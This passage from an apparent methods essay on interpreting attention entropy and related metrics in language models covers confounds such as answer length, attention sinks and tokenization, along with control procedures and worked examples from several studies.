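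The problems came from four benchmarks, whose prompts may differ in length, and the paper reports no control for length. Its result seems to contradict van Dijk's finding that wrong answers contain extremely concentrated attention rows. Both can be true, since attention can become more diffuse on average while a few rows become sharper, but neither study tested this.

Answer length is a second possible cue. In HotpotQA, Ostmeier and colleagues asked for answers of one to five words, yet the two Llama models wrote 48 tokens on average. An answer counted as right if it matched the reference exactly, so a full sentence with the correct name could count as wrong. Their alternative criterion, an F1 score above 0.5, has the same problem, because a 35-word answer that contains a two-word reference has an F1 of 0.11. A detector could do well on this dataset by recognizing long answers, and the paper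 reports no test that rules this out.

Van Dijk tested the number of generated tokens as a predictor on TriviaQA and found an AUROC of 0.36. The paper describes this as near chance or weakly reversed, but the score is useful once its sign is changed, since preferring shorter answers gives an AUROC of 0.64. This is well below the attention detector's 0.86, so answer length is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may explain part of it.

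Familiarity is harder to separate from correctness because models usually answer familiar questions correctly. A detector that only recognizes questions resembling the model's training text will do well on most trivia but fail on popular misconceptions, which are familiar and false. The good results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around such misconceptions, don't establish that the detector measures correctness, because it had trained on other questions from the same benchmark. Training a detector on ordinary trivia and testing it on misconceptions would better distinguish the two.

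### Controls

The most direct way to control for difficulty is to compare answers within each question. A researcher samples many answers to each question, keeps the questions with both right and wrong answers, and measures how often the detector scores a right answer above a wrong one to the same question. A detector that uses only information about the question will score 0.5. If Head Entropy still scores near 0.88, it must be using information from the answer or from how the model produced it.

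To control for length, the researcher can train a baseline on the number of tokens in the question, the reasoning and the answer, then add the attention metrics and report the improvement. The baseline should include all three counts together because several weak cues can add up. A stricter test compares only answers of equal length. The researcher should also grade answers by meaning, so that correct but wordy ones aren't marked wrong.

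To test whether a detector only picks up the model's familiarity with a subject, a researcher can ask questions about stories with invented people. The model can't have memorized the names and facts in these stories, so it has to get the answers from the text. If a detector trained on real trivia still works on these questions, memory alone can't explain its success. For models with public training data, the researcher can instead compare questions whose subjects appear equally often in that data.

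Another control is to give the question and answer to a second model and train a detector on that model's attention. If this detector predicts the first model's errors as well as one trained on the first model's own attention, the signal may lie in the wording of the text, which any reader could pick up. If the detector trained on the first model's attention does much better, it has probably found something specific to how that model produced the answer.

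None of these controls shows that the attention pattern causes the error. Only an intervention on the selected heads could test that. Usama and Chang ran a comparable test on the models' internal vectors. A classifier trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions in the vectors that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5 per cent of answers in one version of the test and 5.5 per cent in another. This removed only information that a linear classifier can read, so the models may have used other information about correctness.

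## Reading a change in the numbers

Engineers usually check attention metrics after changing a prompt, a context length or a model. In the worked row at "city", attention entropy can fall from 1.31 to 0.82 nats in two very different ways, so the fall alone doesn't show that the model focused better, although that is a typical conclusion.

| | Before | Sink grows | "France" gains |
|---|---|---|---|
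| Weight on [BOS] | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weight on "France" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Weight on each other word | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.0045 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Effective positions | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Mean distance in tokens | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| "France" without [BOS], rescaled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Entropy without [BOS], rescaled | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.37 |

In the middle column, only the score of [BOS] has changed, rising from 2.89 to 3.87. The seven words keep their proportions, so the distribution over content is the same as before. If the value vector of [BOS] is zero, the head's output keeps its direction but becomes half as long, so the head contributes less. In the right-hand column, [BOS] keeps its weight of 0.60, and weight moves from the six minor words to "France". The head has become more focused on a word only in the right-hand column, but the entropy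 is the same in both columns.

A growing sink can also raise entropy. If $H_c$ is the entropy of the content words after rescaling, the entropy of the full row rises with the sink's weight $s$ until

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{H_c}}$$

and falls beyond that point. For the example row, the turning point is 0.17. Entropy therefore rises when a weak sink grows from 0.05 to 0.15, and also when a strong one shrinks from 0.80 to 0.60.

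### Rival explanations

An analyst has to rule out several other explanations, including the attention sink, before concluding that the model now draws on different text. In the table, "recency" means the share of attention on the last $k$ tokens.

| Explanation | Attention entropy | Recency | Confidence | Observation that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | Usually up in longer text | Up in shorter text | Up if a longer answer ends predictably | Repeat the comparison at equal length |
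| Sink share | Down when a strong sink grows, up when it shrinks | Up when the sink shrinks | No fixed direction | Recompute without the sink |
| Tokenization | Up when words split into more tokens | Down when words split, up when they merge | Up when easy word endings become tokens | Combine the tokens of each word |
| Position | Up or down | Up when the attended passage moves to the end | Up or down | Swap the passages |
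| A few heads | Up or down | Up or down | Not computed from heads | Show the change in every head |
| Different generated text | Up or down | Up or down | Up if the text is formulaic or repetitive | Feed both versions the same answer |
| Change of source | Up or down | Up or down | Up or down | Edit the passage and compare the answers |

When the model changes, a difference in tokenization can shift these metrics and is easy to overlook. Suppose a new tokenizer splits "France" into two tokens with a weight of 0.10 each. The entropy of the example row rises from 1.31 to 1.45 nats, and the share on the last four tokens falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although the word's total weight is the same. Confidence can also change. A model that predicted "France" with a probability of 0.50 might now give the first token 0.50 and the second 0.98. The average token probability rises to 0.74, although the probability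 of the whole word is 0.49. Adding the attention weights and multiplying the token probabilities within each word removes most of this effect.

An average over heads doesn't show which heads changed. In a layer of 32 heads, a fall of 0.10 nats in the average entropy could mean that every head became slightly sharper, or that entropy fell by 1.6 nats in each of two heads and stayed the same in the other 30.

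Confidence can also rise because the final scores were rescaled, for example by a lower sampling temperature. If the ranking of the candidate tokens hasn't changed, rescaling is a likely cause.

### Numbers that move together

Two metrics together can rule out explanations that either one alone leaves open. For example, a fall in the first token's share of attention might mean that the sink has gone, but if entropy stays near zero, some other position must hold the weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports entropy for this reason. The paper also tracks the largest value in the vectors that enter each layer, because sinks usually occur alongside a few extremely large components. It keeps this measure separate because earlier experiments had reduced the large components without reducing the sink.

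Attention entropy and output entropy can also move in opposite directions, as they did in some of the small models that Adeseye and colleagues tested. In one model, output entropy fell from 0.528 to 0.002 between the first and last fifths of the answers, while attention entropy rose. The researchers suggest that broader attention may mean the model is gathering more context, but attention entropy could also rise simply because the text gets longer. With a question of 50 tokens and an answer of 400, a head that spreads its weight evenly gains about 1.5 nats between the first fifth and the last. The very low output entropy may come from stock phrases or repetition, and reading the answers would show whether it does.

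*Counting on Thinking* (2026) gave four language models a series of games within one conversation, each with its own stimuli to weigh as evidence, and measured attention at the point of the final answer. Between the first three games and games 8 to 10, normalized attention entropy fell from 0.630 to 0.607, and the share of attention on the current game's stimuli fell from 0.0445 to 0.0379. At first glance, the two declines together might suggest that attention was concentrating on something other than the evidence.

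The growing length of the conversation can account for the falls in both normalized entropy and the stimuli's share of attention. If the early games had 1,000 visible tokens, raw entropy rose even though normalized entropy fell, as long as the later games had more than about 1,300. The stimuli also make up a smaller part of a longer conversation. If every game adds the same amount of text, the current game fills an average of 61 per cent of the conversation in games 1 to 3 and 11 per cent in games 8 to 10. The stimuli's share of attention fell by only 15 per cent, so on that assumption it grew more than fourfold relative to an even spread of attention. Both changes had a p-value of 0.00004 after correction for multiple tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but this does not rule out length. The paper also states that its tests do not establish causal effects.

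Higher confidence with a lower passage share is the change most likely to alarm someone who wants a model to answer from a document. Suppose a new prompt raises the probability of the answer from 0.70 to 0.90, while the share of attention on the document falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The model may now be answering from memory, but a larger attention sink would also lower the share, as would a prompt that asks the model to reason before it answers. A model that reasons first may quote the document and then attend to the quotation when it writes the answer. The passage share then falls while recency and confidence rise, although the document is still the source.

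A researcher can tell these cases apart by changing the fact in the document, but only if the model then writes new reasoning. If Lyon replaces Paris in the document but the old reasoning about Paris remains, the model may still answer Paris, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it ignores the document.

### Entropy that rises as performance falls

Some of the best evidence for treating entropy as a warning sign comes from an experiment in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The experiment studied parallel context encoding, a shortcut for long prompts that splits the context into pieces and has the model process each one separately. Only the question at the end can attend to all the pieces. This saves computation, but the model has never seen such input in training.

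The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on contexts of about 8,000 tokens. Apart from perplexity, the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Context | Perplexity on text | Learning from examples | Questions about documents | Synthetic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 5.35 | 66.0 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 pieces | 6.92 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 41.0 |
| 64 pieces | 10.46 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 0.0 |

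The attention entropy of the final tokens, averaged over all layers and heads, rose with the number of pieces. The total number of tokens stayed the same, so length cannot explain the rise. On ordinary text, the correlation between this entropy and performance was about 0.95.

Part of the rise in entropy could come from having more sinks. Zhang and colleagues found that every piece has its own sink at the beginning, and that later tokens attend to all of them. If a head puts 0.60 of its weight on one sink, dividing that weight evenly among 64 sinks adds 2.5 nats to its entropy without changing the weights on content. The key vectors were also shorter than usual, which made the attention scores smaller and the softmax flatter. Measuring entropy without the first tokens of each piece would show how much of the rise remains.

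Zhang and colleagues note that correlation does not imply causation, so they tried two ways of lowering entropy. The first puts the same short instruction before every piece, which gives the pieces a shared attention sink. The wording of the instruction hardly matters, and in early tests even line breaks helped. The second scores each piece by its five largest attention weights, keeps only the best few pieces and rescales their weights.

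Both methods reduced entropy and improved the results, especially with many pieces. With 64 pieces, the best version of the selection method for each task raised the score for learning from examples from 10.8 to 36.2, for questions about documents from 33.0 to 49.5, and for synthetic recall from 0 to 24.9. All three scores were still well below those for the undivided context, even though selection sometimes pushed entropy below the level of ordinary attention. Keeping only one piece, which should concentrate attention even more, did worse than keeping two on all three tasks.

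Neither method changes entropy alone. The shared instruction also changes the key and value vectors throughout each piece, and selection also removes distracting text. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the keys with those from the undivided context but kept the value vectors from the separate pieces. This consistently beat their two methods only on ordinary text, which suggests that the problem lies partly in the information stored in the value vectors and not only in the attention weights. A cleaner test of entropy would multiply all attention scores by a constant, as Zayed and colleagues did with classifiers, and change nothing else.

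### Similar entropy, different results

Training on long texts lowers attention entropy, but how much it falls does not predict how well a model retrieves information. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* compares models of 600 million parameters whose full-attention heads had query, key and value vectors of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The models with wider heads had fewer of them, so the total size stayed the same. All were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 262,144 tokens.

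The second stage lowered average entropy for every head size, but the resulting entropy only partly matched scores on the RULER retrieval benchmark. The narrowest heads had the highest entropy and the lowest score, 31.3, which is consistent with sharper attention helping retrieval. Heads of 256 and 512, however, had similar entropy but scored 35.5 and 41.2. This gap is uncertain because each average covers only three training runs, and the individual scores overlap (31.3 to 38.0 for heads of 256 and 35.6 to 47.3 for heads of 512). The gap was larger in models of 3 billion parameters, at 36.7 against 50.9, but those figures come from single runs, and the study measured entropy only in the smaller models.

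Another experiment shows why attention metrics might miss the difference. The researchers repeated the second stage while keeping the query, key, value and output matrices fixed. The retrieval score changed by 0.0, 4.0 and 7.4 points for the three head sizes, compared with first-stage models whose attention scores they had sharpened for long texts. Training those matrices too added about 2 points at every size. Most of the advantage of wider heads therefore appeared when only the rest of the network was training. The attention rows could still change, because the vectors entering each layer changed. The paper concludes that sharper attention may contribute to better retrieval, but average concentration does not explain the advantage of wider heads.

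Comparing entropy between model designs requires knowing each design's maximum. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids demonstrate a rule, and the model must apply it to a new grid. For the two standard language models, they measured attention from the new grid to everything visible in the prompt. The third model has a separate encoder that reads the prompt, so they measured its attention only over the new grid and rescaled it.

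The maximum entropy is therefore the logarithm of the prompt length for the first two models and the logarithm of the grid length for the third. If the prompt has 8,000 tokens and the grid 500, these maximums are 9.0 and 6.2 nats. An entropy of 4.6 nats is then about half the maximum for the first two models and three quarters of the maximum for the third.

Nishat and colleagues plotted entropy for two puzzles that every model solved after training on large grids and failed after training on small ones. In the model with the encoder, training on large grids lowered entropy to about 1 nat in the final layers. In another model, Qwen3-1.7B, entropy was almost identical in every layer after either kind of training. A model can thus go from failure to success with a large change in entropy or with hardly any. We can't tell which is more common from two puzzles that were chosen for their outcomes.

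The researchers also blocked attention from one part of the prompt at a time, in five neighboring layers, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the right answer. In the model with the encoder, attention to the new grid was diffuse in many layers, yet blocking the demonstrations made the right answer less likely over a long stretch of layers. The entropy measurement left out the demonstrations, so it could not have shown this effect.

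The paper divides each change in log-probability by the size of the original value, so a fall of 0.1 counts as 100 per cent if the original was −0.1 and as 10 per cent if it was −1. Nishat and colleagues therefore compare the direction and timing of the effects between models, but not their size. They also write that lower entropy means "more concentrated attention, not better reasoning", and decline to draw causal conclusions about the designs.

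### A procedure for comparisons

The following steps remove the rival explanations roughly in order of cost. The last one is necessary for any claim about reliance.

1. **Fix the text.** Feed both versions the same answer instead of letting each write its own, a method known as teacher forcing. Suppose the old prompt leads to a long explanation with an average attention entropy of 2.4 nats, and the new prompt to a one-line answer with 1.9. If the one-line answer also gives 1.9 after the old prompt, the fall comes from the answer and not from the prompt. It is best to test both answers with both prompts, because either text may be one that the other version would never write.

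2. **Match the length.** Compare the same number of visible tokens. If the change consists of adding a passage, the baseline should contain an unrelated passage of equal length in the same place.

3. **Report the metrics with and without the sink.** Give the sink's share as well, and include every sink, not only the first token.

4. **Keep the heads separate.** Subtract the old value from the new one in each head before averaging anything, then show the whole range of differences. Xue and colleagues also report a measure of head diversity, the standard deviation of the weights across heads at each position, averaged over positions. Between different models, only such overall distributions are comparable, since their heads don't match up.

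5. **Compare with harmless rewordings.** Paraphrase the old prompt, for example in 20 ways that keep its meaning, and measure how much the metric varies. If its standard deviation is 0.08 nats, a change of 0.05 after the edit is no larger than the effect of ordinary rewording.

6. **Correct for many comparisons.** In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 will pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value below 0.00005. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Usama and Chang used for some of their comparisons, is less strict. It sorts the p-values and limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. At a limit of 5 per cent, the tenth-smallest of 1,024 p-values passes if it is no larger than 0.0005. Whatever the method, the selected heads should show the same change on new prompts.

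7. **Intervene on the passage in question.** Replace the relevant fact and let the model write a new answer. For comparison, make an edit of similar size elsewhere in the text. If the answer follows the first edit and ignores the second, the claim that the model relied on the passage has support.

### One comparison worked through

*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment on human readers that suits most of these steps. Readers sometimes accept an incoherent story because an earlier word matches what comes next. In one of the Dutch texts, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The "again" is wrong because she had not eaten an apple before, but the earlier mention of an apple can keep readers from noticing the mistake.

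The researchers used 36 such stories, each in four versions that differ only in the first two nouns. The table shows two models' average surprisal, in bits, at the final noun and its article. GEITje is a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, and the other has 125 million.

| Megan ate | She did not eat | GEITje | Small GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Apple | Pear | 4.7 | 7.1 |
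| Pear | Apple | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Pear | Pear | 17.4 | 13.3 |

The last two rows are both incoherent, but mentioning an apple roughly halves GEITje's surprisal. Someone might explain this by writing that "the matching word changed the model's attention entropy, so its heads track coherence".

The change in surprisal easily passes the early steps. The two versions differ in only one earlier noun and end with the same words, so differences in generated text can't explain the change. The gap of 8.9 bits is more than ten times its standard error. Replacing the noun is an intervention on the input, so the gap shows that the prediction depends on that noun.

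The models' predictions also depend on more than whether a word has already occurred. The second and third versions each mention an apple once, but GEITje's surprisal is lower when the apple is the fruit that Megan ate. That mention is also farther from the end, so recency cannot explain the difference. In a second experiment with two people in each story, the order of the two clauses had no significant effect on the Dutch-only models' surprisal.

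The claim about attention is weaker. Takmaz and colleagues measured the entropy of every head in a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 at the word "again", after removing the weight on that word itself and rescaling the rest. Between the two incoherent versions, entropy rose in some heads and fell in others, mostly in the later half of the layers. An average over all heads could have hidden these differences. But the calculation includes the first token of the text, so some of the differences may reflect a larger or smaller attention sink at that token. Takmaz and colleagues also warn that diffuse attention doesn't necessarily mean confusion, since a head may have to gather information from several words.

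Timing is also a problem, because at "again" the causal mask hides the final "apple", so neither story is incoherent yet. Both could still continue with a pear. The only difference the heads can respond to is that one story names two fruits and the other names the same fruit twice. The two coherent versions differ in the same way, so if the same heads changed there, they would be responding to repetition rather than coherence.

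To test whether the heads matter, the researchers set the value vectors of the 25 heads with the largest entropy differences to zero. Medium GPT-2 has 384 heads, so about 19 would pass an uncorrected 5 per cent test by chance, and it is important to check other texts. In the original stories, surprisal stayed the same when both earlier fruits were pears and changed in the other three versions. The second experiment gave a similar pattern. In a third, which used "too" instead of "again", surprisal changed in every version.

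Takmaz and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a shared mechanism that encodes coherence, although they add that it may depend on the particular word. The first two experiments also fit a simpler explanation, that the heads help to copy earlier words. In that case, removing them should have little effect when the story contains no earlier apple to copy. Zeroing 25 randomly chosen heads would show whether the effect is specific to the selected ones.

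In 36 Dutch stories, changing an earlier noun to match the final one lowered GEITje's average surprisal at the final noun from 17.4 to 8.5 bits, so the prediction depended on the earlier noun. In one story, for example, the fruit that Megan did not eat changed from a pear to an apple, and the final noun was "apple". Removing 25 heads from a smaller model changed its predictions mainly when the final noun had already appeared in the story. To claim that those heads track coherence, researchers would need to measure them after the final noun and compare coherent and incoherent stories with the same pattern of repeated words.
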